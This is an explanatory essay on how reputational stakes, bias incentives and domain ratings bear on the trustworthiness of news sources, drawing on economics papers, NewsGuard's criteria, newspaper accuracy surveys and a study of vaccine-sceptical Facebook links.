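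Sources also differ in temptation. Suppose the department's temptations run from 0 to 300, because an all-clear saves it from replacing pipes, but its p and L match those in the first row. It will publish 73% of tempting falsehoods, and its likelihood ratio will be about 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the first source. An assistant therefore can't tell whether a stake is enough from its size alone.

### Honesty, care and competence

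The calculation so far assumes that a source always knows which stories are false. Suppose that it mistakes 15% of false stories for true ones, however hard it tries, and publishes them in good faith. The source in the first row will now publish that 15% plus a fifth of the other 85%, or 32% of false stories. Its likelihood ratio drops to 2.8, and your belief rises only to 55%. Raising the stake can eliminate the lies but not the mistakes, so even an infinite stake would leave the ratio at 6 and your belief at 72%.

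Stakes therefore affect a source's choices. They can make it more honest and more careful, because skipping a check saves money and that saving is part of G. They don't directly make anyone better at interpreting a water test. The national newspaper had a great deal to lose with each of its twenty water stories, and it still got eight wrong. A publisher with a lot at stake may hire better reporters over the years, but an assistant could assess their skill more directly from the publisher's track record.

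### Building trust and spending it

A source can also earn trust in order to abuse it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled the choice of whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. Such a person benefits from becoming credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that credibility.

Under the condition for honesty, a good record can mislead. A source with a pL of 45 will be accurate whenever it would gain less than 45 by lying, and will lie the first time it would gain more. Until then, its record looks the same as that of a source that would never lie. A hundred accurate reports on small matters are evidence of competence, but they don't help a reader tell these two sources apart. For instance, years of fair kettle reviews don't show how a website will treat a mattress company that pays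 it $500 for every sale. A track record is most useful when it includes claims on which the source could have gained as much by lying as it could now.

A dishonest source can exploit its reputation more than once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial insiders and gurus whose private information is imperfect. Because honest advisers are sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can repeatedly mislead investors, appear merely unlucky, and never be fully found out. Suppose that an honest tipster correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall 70% of the time, and that a dishonest one with equally good information reverses one tip in five. The dishonest tipster will still be right 62% of the time. On average, it would take about 200 tips for the record to favour dishonesty by 20 to 1, and few readers will track a tipster's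 results for that long.

Benabou and Laroque suggest that it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify. Such a rule reduces G, as does a newsroom's ban on reporters owning shares in the companies they cover. An assistant estimating how honest a source is likely to be should look for such rules as well as for large stakes.

Promises are easier to check than reports of fact. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies players who announce what they intend to do before acting. If a mayor promises to publish water test results on Friday, everyone will know by Saturday whether he kept his word. A politician can build a reputation for honesty by keeping such promises, but that reputation is only weak evidence about the truth of claims that nobody can check.

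### Lawsuits, bets and confident claims

A publisher can also be sued, mainly for defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a false statement. In the United States, since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials can win only if they show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The threat of damages therefore discourages lies more than honest mistakes. In England, a publisher generally has to prove that the statement was substantially true or establish some other defence, so carelessness is riskier there.

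In both countries, defamation law penalises only falsehoods that damage someone's reputation. If the newspaper falsely accuses a named official of hiding the lead result, she can sue. If it falsely reports that the water passed the lead test, nobody can sue for defamation, even though children may be drinking lead. The threat of a lawsuit is a reason to give more weight to a newspaper's accusations, especially against people who can afford lawyers, but not to its reassurances.

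Even a very large legal stake may not prevent falsehoods. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Dominion Voting Systems, after broadcasting false claims that the company's machines had rigged the 2020 presidential election. Fox may have expected to gain more from keeping viewers happy than it would lose, or it may have misjudged how likely it was to have to pay. A stake deters a source only to the extent that the source expects to lose it, and outsiders can only estimate that expectation.

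Legal risk can also differ between two statements by the same source. The chief executive of a listed American company has to certify its financial reports to the regulator, and faces criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one, but does not have to certify the company's blog. If the blog and a certified report give different revenue figures, an assistant should normally prefer the report's. Shapiro found that a legal minimum standard of quality reduces what sellers can gain by cutting quality while relying on their good reputations, so smaller price premiums are enough to keep them honest. Rules on certified reports may have a similar effect by preventing the most profitable lies.

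A source can also create a stake by offering a bet. Suppose the retired water chemist offers to pay $900 if the water passed, in return for $100 if it failed. If she thinks the probability of failure is q, she expects to make 100q − 900(1 − q) dollars, which is positive only if q is above 90%. The offer is good evidence of what she believes if somebody could accept it and she has no other reason to make it. A company that expects to earn a million dollars from a false claim could treat a $900 loss as an advertising expense.

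A bounty for disproof also pays other people to look for errors, which raises p as well as L. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books. The sum is tiny, but it gives thousands of capable readers a reason to look. A much larger bounty may be less informative if the person offering it controls the terms. In 2011 Stefan Lanka, a German biologist who denies that the measles virus exists, offered €100,000 for scientific proof of it. David Bardens, a doctor, sent him six papers and sued when Lanka refused to pay. Bardens won in 2015, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year because the offer had required the proof to be in a single publication. Lanka's terms had left him with little chance of losing the money.

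Speakers can also raise their stake by sounding sure. *Confidence as an Expression of Commitment* (Vullioud et al., 2017) argues that a confident speaker accepts a greater loss of trust if the message turns out to be wrong. In its experiments, people were more inclined to trust confident advisers than hesitant ones, but confident advisers lost more trust when their advice proved mistaken. They lost less if people had followed the advice for some other reason, such as the adviser's competence. Confidence is therefore informative when the audience will find out whether the speaker was right and remember who made the claim. An anonymous Reddit user can sound certain and then abandon the account, so an assistant should not treat an emphatic tone as evidence unless an identifiable person or organisation would lose reputation by being wrong.

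### Speaking against one's own interest

In the cases so far, the source would gain from a lie, and only the fear of losing something holds it back. Testimony against interest is a statement that appears to harm the speaker's own position. Lying in this way would bring the speaker a loss, so G is negative and the condition for honesty holds even if nobody would ever discover the lie.

Suppose the water department admits failure in 40 of every 100 towns where the water failed, and mistakenly announces failure in 1 of every 100 where it passed. Its admission then has a likelihood ratio of 40. If the water fails in one town in ten, the admission raises the probability of failure from 10% to about 82%. The department's all-clear in the earlier example had a ratio of one half and lowered the probability only to about 5%. Giving the department a single trust score would hide this difference.

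Loi's condition that the speaker really made the statement matters because the speaker's opponents have a motive to invent a damaging admission. Suppose activists circulate a fake admission in another 10 of every 100 towns, whatever the test result. A resident who can't tell the fakes from real statements will see an admission in 50 of every 100 towns where the water failed and in 11 of every 100 where it passed. The ratio falls from 40 to about 4.5, and the probability of failure after seeing an admission falls from 82% to 34%. An assistant that reads "even the water department admits it" on an activist's page should look for the statement on the department's own website before giving it much weight.

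It is harder to establish that a source really stands to lose something by making a statement. Loi lists material consequences, such as losing funding or a job, social ones, such as losing standing among peers, and psychological ones, such as having to contradict one's past commitments. A statement can seem to risk such consequences when it doesn't. ExxonMobil has publicly supported a carbon tax for years, which looks like an oil company arguing against its interest. In 2021, Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative outlet, secretly filmed one of the company's lobbyists, who said that such a tax was never going to happen and that supporting it provided a good talking point. The company said the remarks didn't represent its position. But if the lobbyist was right that the tax would never happen, ExxonMobil risked very little by endorsing it.

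Spence's condition on signals applies here too. A conservative institute that endorses a carbon tax may lose donors whether or not the tax is a good idea. Its willingness to risk that loss is evidence for the tax only if it would have been less willing to do so for a policy it thought was bad. This is plausible if the institute has studied the subject and cares about getting it right, but less so if it has just found a richer donor who supports the tax.

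A politician who criticises their own party may be preparing to join another one, and a former executive who denounces an industry may have a book to sell. Such motives don't make the testimony worthless. Loi says that a statement can serve the speaker's interests in one way and still harm them in another, so an assistant would have to compare the gain with the loss. The former executive, for example, may have given up a career worth far more than the book.

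The assistant also needs to know what people would normally expect the speaker to say. Loi wants the assistant to base this expectation on documented commitments and public statements, because stereotypes would distort the weighting. An assistant that assumes all farmers oppose limits on pesticides will give too much weight to a farmer who supports them. That farmer may have sold organic vegetables for twenty years and stand to gain from the limits.

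## When does protecting a reputation make a source less truthful?

The condition that compares G with pL assumes that a source loses its reputation only when somebody exposes a falsehood. But readers often never find out whether a report was true, so they judge the source by how plausible the report sounded or by what it seemed to reveal about the source's sympathies. A source can then protect its reputation by withholding the truth.

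### Readers who judge accuracy by agreement

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that protecting a reputation can make an outlet less truthful even when readers want only the truth and the outlet wants only to be thought accurate. Their argument starts from how readers judge an outlet's accuracy. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper probably has bad information or poor judgement.

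Suppose the water passes its lead test in 80 of every 100 towns, and residents know this. Half of all newspapers are excellent and always find the true result. The other half are ordinary, and their investigations are right 90% of the time. Over 100 towns, an excellent newspaper reports 20 failures. An ordinary newspaper that prints whatever it finds reports 26, made up of 18 real failures and 8 false alarms. A report of failure is therefore a little more likely to come from an ordinary newspaper. A resident who reads one, and never learns the truth, should lower their estimate of the chance that the newspaper is excellent from 50% to 43%. A report that the water passed would raise it to 52%.

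So an ordinary newspaper loses standing by reporting a failure, even a real one. This gives it a reason to report some of the failures it finds as passes, until it reports 20 failures in 100 towns, as an excellent newspaper would. If it reported fewer than 20, a report of failure would become a sign of quality. To get down to 20, it has to suppress 6 of its 26 findings of failure. It can't tell which of the 26 are false alarms, so about 4 of the 6 will be real failures.

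This slant weakens only the newspaper's reports that the water passed. Their likelihood ratio in favour of a pass falls from 9 to 3, because the newspaper now uses some of them to conceal a failure. Its reports of failure keep their ratio of 9, because it suppresses real failures and false alarms in the same proportion. An assistant that knew what a newspaper's readers expected could give more weight to stories that contradicted those expectations.

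### When the truth comes out later

The temptation shrinks if residents will eventually learn the result, because a newspaper that turns out to be wrong can't be an excellent one. An ordinary newspaper that finds a failure is right 18 times out of 26, so it does better to print the story if the truth will come out. If its future income rises in proportion to its reputation, the temptation disappears once residents learn the truth about three stories in ten.

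Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback every day. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies in which rain followed a forecast of a 20% chance about 20% of the time. They also checked whether sports editors at *The New York Times* favoured local teams when predicting football games between 1994 and 2000. Compared with the betting odds, the editors picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often, so they showed no general bias towards New York teams. Feedback is much scarcer for coverage of a foreign war, a tax reform or the evidence on climate change, so a newspaper's good record on football is a poor guide to how far it slants its war coverage.

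Competitors can supply the missing feedback by exposing one another's errors. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared 58 American television markets and found that stations gave George W. Bush and Al Gore more equal speaking time in 2000 in markets where more stations broadcast local news. This is only indirect support, because equal time isn't the same as accuracy. Their model predicts that having more outlets won't help if one company owns them all, because the outlets share a reputation and would damage it by contradicting one another. An assistant that finds the same story in five newspapers should check whether they have the same owner.

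### Readers who want to be agreed with

Competition looks less helpful if readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) concluded in *The Market for News* that when such readers share the same beliefs, competing newspapers cut their prices but all slant their stories in the same direction. When readers disagree, newspapers cater to different groups and slant towards the extremes. A Harvard Magazine article, also titled *The Market for News*, recounts the economists' example of unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper announces growing fears of recession above a photograph of people queuing for benefits. Another reports that the rate "inched up" and quotes a strategist who thinks a soft labour market is good for profits.

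Somebody who reads both newspapers can correct for the slant, and an assistant can do so with far less effort than a person. But reading widely doesn't help when the whole audience shares a prejudice. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote a 1938 account of newspaper editors in the American South, who privately opposed mob violence but almost all condoned lynching in print, because their papers depended on the goodwill of local readers. Their reputational stake was the reason they wrote against their own views. An assistant that counted their newspapers as independent witnesses, each made credible by that stake, would have become more confident that lynching was acceptable with every editorial it read.

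The two theories differ on competition because they make different assumptions about how readers react when a rival proves their newspaper wrong. Some readers want the truth and will leave, while others want agreement and may resent the rival. In a 2002 survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. Either theory could explain these results. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, though, an outlet with equal numbers of readers on each side reports honestly, because a slant that impresses one half makes the other half suspicious. The make-up of an outlet's audience may therefore be a better guide to its honesty than the audience's size.

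### Experts who are afraid of looking biased

Experts also have to worry about what their advice suggests about their motives. Suppose a town council hires an engineer to say whether it should replace its water pipes. Half of such engineers are honest and are right 80% of the time. The other half secretly work for pipe manufacturers and always recommend replacement. If the engineer advises against replacement, the council can be sure that she is honest. If she recommends it, the chance that she is honest falls from 50% to 17% if the pipes turn out to have been sound, and to 44% if they turn out to have needed replacing. Being proved right limits the damage to her reputation but doesn't prevent it, so later feedback is a weaker remedy here than for newspapers.

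Morris (2001) analysed this problem in *Political Correctness*. An honest engineer who wants the council to listen to her next year may advise against replacement now, even though she has found lead. Morris's own example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. She recommends it anyway, because policymakers who thought she was racist would ignore her other advice. Policymakers who understand this will also discount the recommendations of her colleagues who sincerely support affirmative action. If advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information.

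According to Morris, concern for reputation also has two benefits, either of which can outweigh the loss. It makes biased advisers moderate their advice, and judging advisers by what they say helps listeners identify the biased ones. When experts would lose standing by giving one answer, their agreement on the other is weaker evidence than it would be on a neutral subject. But dissenters aren't necessarily sincere. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations.

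*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes an honest expert who does harm because he fears looking bad. A mechanic can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine, but motorists can't. Dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them. An honest mechanic who has just replaced several worn-out engines therefore looks dishonest. To improve his record, he may give the next car a tune-up even if it needs a new engine. Motorists who foresee this stay away, and the honest mechanic goes out of business.

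Ely and Välimäki found that such losses are avoidable if everyone involved has long-term aims. For instance, a taxi company that expects to use the same mechanic for years may find it worthwhile to let him prove himself. Better records are less promising. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a market in which motorists see only a mechanic's recent repairs still collapses if they can see far enough back. If they can't, the market survives only because the record is too short to affect anyone's choice.

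An assistant could make sources less truthful by scoring them on what is easy to count. Suppose it trusted fact-checkers more when they found equal numbers of falsehoods from both political parties. A fact-checker that had just caught one party in three falsehoods would then have a reason to judge that party's fourth too leniently.

### Being wrong in company

A source can also protect its reputation for competence by agreeing with its peers. Scharfstein and Stein explained why in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), a study of managers who want to look clever. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they notice the same facts, while poor managers make unrelated mistakes. A manager who is wrong therefore looks less incompetent if everybody else was wrong too, because the mistake can be put down to bad luck. As Morris notes, managers will therefore sometimes say what is expected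 instead of revealing what they privately know.

Herding reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose the local newspaper reports that the water failed, and a reporter at another newspaper investigates for herself. If she printed whatever she found, she would confirm 90 of every 100 true stories and 10 of every 100 false ones, so her agreement would multiply the likelihood ratio by 9. But suppose that half the time when her findings contradict the first newspaper, she is afraid to say so and confirms its story instead. She will then confirm 95 of every 100 true stories and 55 of every 100 false ones, so her agreement will multiply the ratio by only 1.7. An assistant that looked for copied wording would find none, because she did her own reporting.

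### Misleading with true statements

An outlet that wants to please its audience seldom has to print anything false. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News began its report by saying that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fighting off ambushes. *The New York Times* added that Iraqis disputed the death toll, and Al Jazeera wrote that the only bodies at the hospital were civilians. All three reports could be accurate, though they leave very different impressions.

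In *Bounded Distrust*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that even biased outlets keep to certain rules, because breaking them would cause a huge scandal. A liberal who distrusts Fox News would still believe its live coverage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, since inventing a shooting would go far beyond anything Fox has done. Misleading emphasis causes much less scandal. Alexander's example is a *Washington Post* article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln admired Karl Marx. It said Lincoln was regularly reading Marx, on the grounds that he read a newspaper Marx wrote for. A few critics objected and the matter was soon forgotten.

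If Alexander is right, a single outlet needs at least two likelihood ratios. The ratio should be high for specific facts that the outlet asserts in its own voice and that others could quickly disprove, but it may be close to 1 for the overall impression a story leaves. An assistant that summarises a story in one sentence is likely to pass on the impression and leave out the facts.

A summary may also drop the attribution. Astral Codex Ten's follow-up, *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, discusses a *New York Times* report about an Iraqi defector who said he had worked on secret weapons facilities. The defector did say so, and government experts did call his information reliable, but he may well have been lying. The report was therefore true, but a summary stating that Iraq had such facilities would probably be false.

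Alexander also draws conclusions from what experts avoid saying. He thinks Swedish academics try to suppress findings that immigrants commit some crimes at higher rates, yet he has never heard one flatly deny that immigrants do. He therefore takes climate scientists seriously when they flatly state that humans are warming the planet. *How to Bounded Distrust*, a guide by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, applies similar reasoning to news articles. If a fact that would have helped the story is missing, the reporter probably couldn't establish it. One commenter tried this on a Reuters article about the 2023 riot in Brazil's capital. The article didn't mention anyone inside the government buildings being hurt or afraid, so the commenter inferred that the buildings were presumably empty, and another outlet confirmed that Congress had been in recess. But the commenter thought another of the inferences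 sounded like a wild conspiracy theory. One success is very little evidence for the method, because it could be used to read almost anything into an omission.

In *On Bounded Distrust*, Mowshowitz accepts the core of Alexander's argument but says that outlets follow the rules less than they used to, because breaking them now has milder consequences. He also denies that everybody knows where the lines are, and says he isn't sure himself. He would still believe Fox's report from Yankee Stadium, for reasons that an assistant could check one by one. The report makes a specific physical claim, anyone could soon disprove it, it doesn't suit Fox's politics, and Fox isn't in the habit of telling that sort of lie. He would put the probability that the story was true at about 95% if there were no live footage and it did suit the outlet's politics. He makes an exception for cases where the stakes are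 so high that an outlet might sacrifice its whole reputation for one lie.

Alexander's claim about outright falsehoods is harder to defend for fringe outlets. In the follow-up he argues that even Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy website, mostly arranges true facts in a misleading way. One of its articles on the Sandy Hook school shooting relied on a real FBI table that listed no murders in the town, apparently because the state police had handled the case. But as his commenters pointed out, a court had ordered Jones to pay $965 million for falsely claiming that the shooting was a hoax and the grieving parents were actors. Hanania argues in *Why the Media is Honest and Good* that Alexander gives the mainstream American press too little credit for honesty.

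Another objection concerns whoever decides which lies a source wouldn't tell. In the comments on his post *Conflict Theory of Bounded Distrust*, Zack Davis points out that a listener can't tell whether someone who vouches for an authority in this way understands it or is in league with it. A commenter replied that understanding isn't complicity, since an honest police officer recognises a veiled bribe as easily as a corrupt one does. That is true, but the listener still has to work out whether the officer is honest. Users have the same problem when they rely on an assistant's sense of what a newspaper would never invent, so it would help if the assistant gave reasons like those on Mowshowitz's list.

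### Whose good opinion is at stake

Before giving weight to a source's reputational stake, an assistant should ask whose good opinion the source wants to keep and whether those people reward accuracy. For example, California requires regular emissions tests for cars and lets drivers choose the testing station. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts* found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A station can therefore build an excellent reputation among drivers by being lenient, and the state, which wants accurate results, would have to catch it.

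Fox News faced a similar audience in November 2020. Court filings in the Dominion case showed that its staff worried viewers would leave for a rival, Newsmax, after Fox correctly projected that Joe Biden would win Arizona. Telling the truth had put Fox's reputation with those viewers at risk, and that reputation was worth a lot of money.

People are more likely to reward accuracy if they act on a report, suffer when it is wrong, and find out in time to go elsewhere. Grain traders who pay for harvest forecasts meet all three conditions, while readers of a newspaper's foreign coverage usually meet none. A water laboratory may serve both a hospital that needs to know about any lead and a water department that has promised clean water and may prefer a laboratory that doesn't find much. The laboratory's fear of losing the hospital's business is a reason to believe it when it reports that water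 is safe, but its fear of losing the department's business is a reason to doubt it.

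## How well does a news outlet's reputation predict the accuracy of its stories?

In theory, the fear of losing its reputation can make a newspaper more or less truthful, depending on what its readers reward. Researchers usually measure an outlet's reputation by its domain rating, and they often use that rating to estimate how trustworthy its individual stories are. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) did this for links that US politicians shared. An assistant could do the same by looking up each page's domain, but this would make sense only if highly rated outlets publish more accurate stories, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

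### Six sets of ratings

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess news sites, rated 8,178 sites, and the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated 3,216. The other sets came from Ad Fontes Media, which scores both outlets and single articles (283 sites); a group of academics (4,767); professional fact-checkers (60); and the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites.

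Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The Iffy index probably accounts for some of the low figures. It lists only bad sites, so Lin and colleagues gave the top score to every site missing from it, including whatdoesitmean.com, a conspiracy site that the fact-checkers scored at 0.

No organisation had rated all 11,520 sites, so Lin and colleagues predicted each missing rating from the site's other ratings. They then used principal component analysis to combine the ratings into the single scale that captured as much of their variation as possible, which was 68%. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and puts Reuters at 1.00, *The New York Times* at 0.86, Fox News at 0.53, Infowars at 0.05 and Natural News, a site that promotes alternative medicine, at 0.

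Lin and colleagues think this agreement suggests that the differences in quality are real. But the raters may agree because they rely on the same impressions, such as whether a site looks professional and what other journalists think of it. If so, their agreement adds little evidence, like agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru. Lin and colleagues accept that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the combined score.

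A news site's standing among other sites may be enough to reproduce much of its reliability rating. In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) estimated the reliability of news sites without reading their articles. They mapped about 900,000 connections among 17,000 English-language sites, based on which sites linked to which, and marked some sites as known to be reliable or unreliable. In one version of the method, a site's score rose when reliable sites linked to it and fell when it linked to unreliable ones. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with scores given by journalists. Several raters could therefore agree closely just by absorbing the same reputation, though their scores may still reflect accuracy, since editors may well link to a site because it is accurate.

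Ratings can also be stable without being accurate. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that NewsGuard rarely changes a site's score, but added that outsiders cannot reproduce or validate the scores.

### What a rating counts

NewsGuard publishes nine criteria in its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

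| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
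| Names its writers and gives information about them | 5 |

NewsGuard's first criterion used to be that a site "does not repeatedly publish false content". Under the current wording, a site fails if its falsehoods reach a level that shows a clear disregard for accuracy. NewsGuard does not estimate how many of a site's stories are wrong under either version. A site passes if its errors are generally minor, so a site that scores 100 can still make many small mistakes.

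A site that failed only the first criterion would score 78, which NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". In practice it would probably lose more, because NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a possible reason for failing the second. Failing both would leave it with 60, just enough for "Credible with Exceptions". If it also left serious errors uncorrected, it would drop to 47.5, and NewsGuard would call it unreliable.

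An accurate site can lose points too. To pass the corrections test, an established site generally has to publish at least one correction a year. This is sensible for a daily newspaper, which is bound to make mistakes, but the retired water chemist might post twenty careful articles in a year and have nothing to correct. She would lose 12.5 points, and more if she hadn't explained how she pays for the blog.

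The criteria on owners, editors and writers add up to 17.5 points. They come closer to measuring a reputational stake than accuracy, because they establish whether anyone identifiable is responsible for the site.

Differences between scores above 90 do not reflect accuracy. A site that fails any of the first five criteria loses at least 10 points, so every site above 90 has passed all five. The only possible scores above 90 are 92.5, 95 and 100, depending on the site's disclosure and labelling. When Lin and colleagues collected their data in 2022, *The New York Times* had 100 and the *Chicago Tribune* about 92. The *Tribune* must have lost points for its disclosure of ownership or its labelling of advertisements.

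Media Bias/Fact Check rates political bias as well as factual reporting. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five of its scores, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The two raters' scores were fairly close for four of the five sites. NewsGuard gave *The New York Times* 1.00 and Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.83, while Fox News got 0.57 and 0.58. They differed more on Before It's News, which publishes conspiracy theories. NewsGuard gave it 0 and Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.42, not far below the 0.50 that both gave the right-wing site Breitbart.

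Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, compared NewsGuard's assessments of 31 Italian outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index. The two organisations agreed on 24 outlets, or 77%. Because most outlets passed both assessments, the organisations would still have agreed on about 61% if each had handed out the same number of passes at random. NewsGuard passed all seven disputed outlets and the Index failed them. The disagreements were mainly about transparency policies, such as whether a site disclosed its owners and funding. Pratelli and Petrocchi found this odd, since such disclosures should be easier to check than whether a headline is sensational.

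### Asking the people in the story

Another way to measure a newspaper's accuracy is to ask the people it writes about. In 1936 the American researcher Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes. About 46% of the articles contained at least one. Scott Maier used the same method in a survey published in 2005. He sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to people cited in them, and 3,287 replied.

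Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey in Europe. People found at least one factual error in 48% of the American stories, 60% of the Swiss ones and 52% of the Italian ones, though only 15% of the Italians surveyed replied. According to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, Maier's American figure rose to 61% when he included subjective errors, which are statements that somebody considered misleading even if the facts were right.

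Most of the errors were small. In the American survey, people complained of misquotation in 21% of stories, a wrong headline in 15%, a wrong number in 13% and a misspelling in 10%. The people surveyed weren't neutral judges. Someone who regrets a remark may insist that the reporter misquoted it, and in earlier research people were less critical of reporters they knew. Reporters often dispute the alleged errors. But in a small Irish study that Porlezza and colleagues describe, the researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and got a similar result, finding errors in 29.

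In Maier's study of corrections, which Slate reported, newspapers corrected only 23 of the flawed stories, less than 2%. Of the people surveyed, 130 said they had asked for a correction, and they got four in total.

This gives a rough value for p, the probability of exposure, in the condition for honesty. If a newspaper fears only having to print a correction, and p is 0.02, then checking a fact is worthwhile only if a correction would be 50 times as bad for the newspaper as the effort of checking. A correction to a job title surely isn't that bad, so reputation gives the newspaper little reason to check job titles. For a false report of lead in the town's water, p should be far higher. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a newspaper careless about job titles is equally careless about reports of lead in the water, or that a newspaper with a strong reputation to protect will get job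 titles right.

### How much depends on the outlet

How far an assistant should rely on a domain rating depends on how much accuracy varies between outlets compared with between stories in the same outlet. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this, but Maier's survey allows a rough calculation for ordinary newspapers. The share of stories with a factual error ranged from 42% at the most accurate newspaper to 57% at the least accurate. Even if every newspaper had been at one of these extremes, differences between newspapers would account for only about 2% of the variation in whether a story contained an error, and differences between stories in the same newspaper would account for the other 98%.

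Suppose an assistant picks one random story from the most accurate newspaper and one from the least accurate. About half the time, both stories or neither will contain an error. In 33% of cases only the less accurate newspaper's story will contain one, and in 18% only the more accurate newspaper's will, so preferring the more accurate newspaper is the right policy, though it won't help very often.

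Some of the 15-point range must also be due to chance. Maier had about 235 replies for each newspaper. With samples of that size, 14 equally accurate newspapers would typically show a range of about 11 points. The five Swiss newspapers ranged only from 57% to 63%, a narrower range than chance alone would typically produce with about 100 replies each.

These surveys are old, and they gave a wrong age the same weight as a serious falsehood. They also covered only respectable regional newspapers, so they don't show how such papers compare with a site like Infowars.

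Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, included misinformation sites, but they measured how accurate stories seemed, not whether they were true. They took the 25 most recent stories from each of 20 mainstream sites and 20 misinformation sites, and asked 1,000 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 headlines each. Mainstream headlines averaged 5.05 and misinformation headlines 4.27. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, was about 0.6 in both groups.

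From these figures, we can estimate that the type of site accounted for about 30% of the variation in the headlines' scores, and differences between headlines from the same type of site accounted for the rest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a headline from a misinformation site would score higher than one from a mainstream site about one time in six.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Participants saw only headlines, and a false headline can sound plausible, so the real gap in accuracy may be wider. But Stewart and colleagues chose two contrasting groups of sites, which makes the type of site look more important than it would in an ordinary mix of outlets.

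We should expect some overlap, because a site that spreads falsehoods also needs true stories to keep its readers. In Stewart and colleagues' model, the most successful misinformation sites published more truth when readers left and more falsehoods when they returned. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reproduce articles from better outlets, such as the Associated Press. An assistant that finds an Associated Press report on a low-quality site should look for the original and judge that, instead of dismissing the report because of where it appeared.

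Existing data may allow a better estimate. Ad Fontes Media has at least three analysts with different political views score each article it rates. Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson (2023), in *Understanding Differences in News Article Interaction Patterns on Facebook*, obtained these scores for 31,408 articles from 1,121 publishers, an average of 28 per publisher. They used article scores because a single publisher's articles can differ in both reliability and bias. They were studying how people shared news and didn't report how large those differences were, but somebody could calculate this from the same data. The result would still depend on the analysts' judgement, and if they knew which outlet had published an article, the outlet's reputation might have influenced their scores.

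### True stories that mislead

Even a perfect measure of factual errors would miss many of the stories that leave readers with false beliefs. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimates how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. All the links circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, when the United States was beginning to vaccinate the public.

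The researchers showed headlines from 130 vaccine stories to thousands of people in randomised experiments and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine was harmful. They used these results to predict the effect of all the other links, and combined the predictions with Facebook's figures on how many people had seen each link.

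CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that links Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered predicted vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, many of them from mainstream outlets, lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The flagged links were more persuasive when people saw them, but few people did. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), flagged links received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, and links to sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1%.

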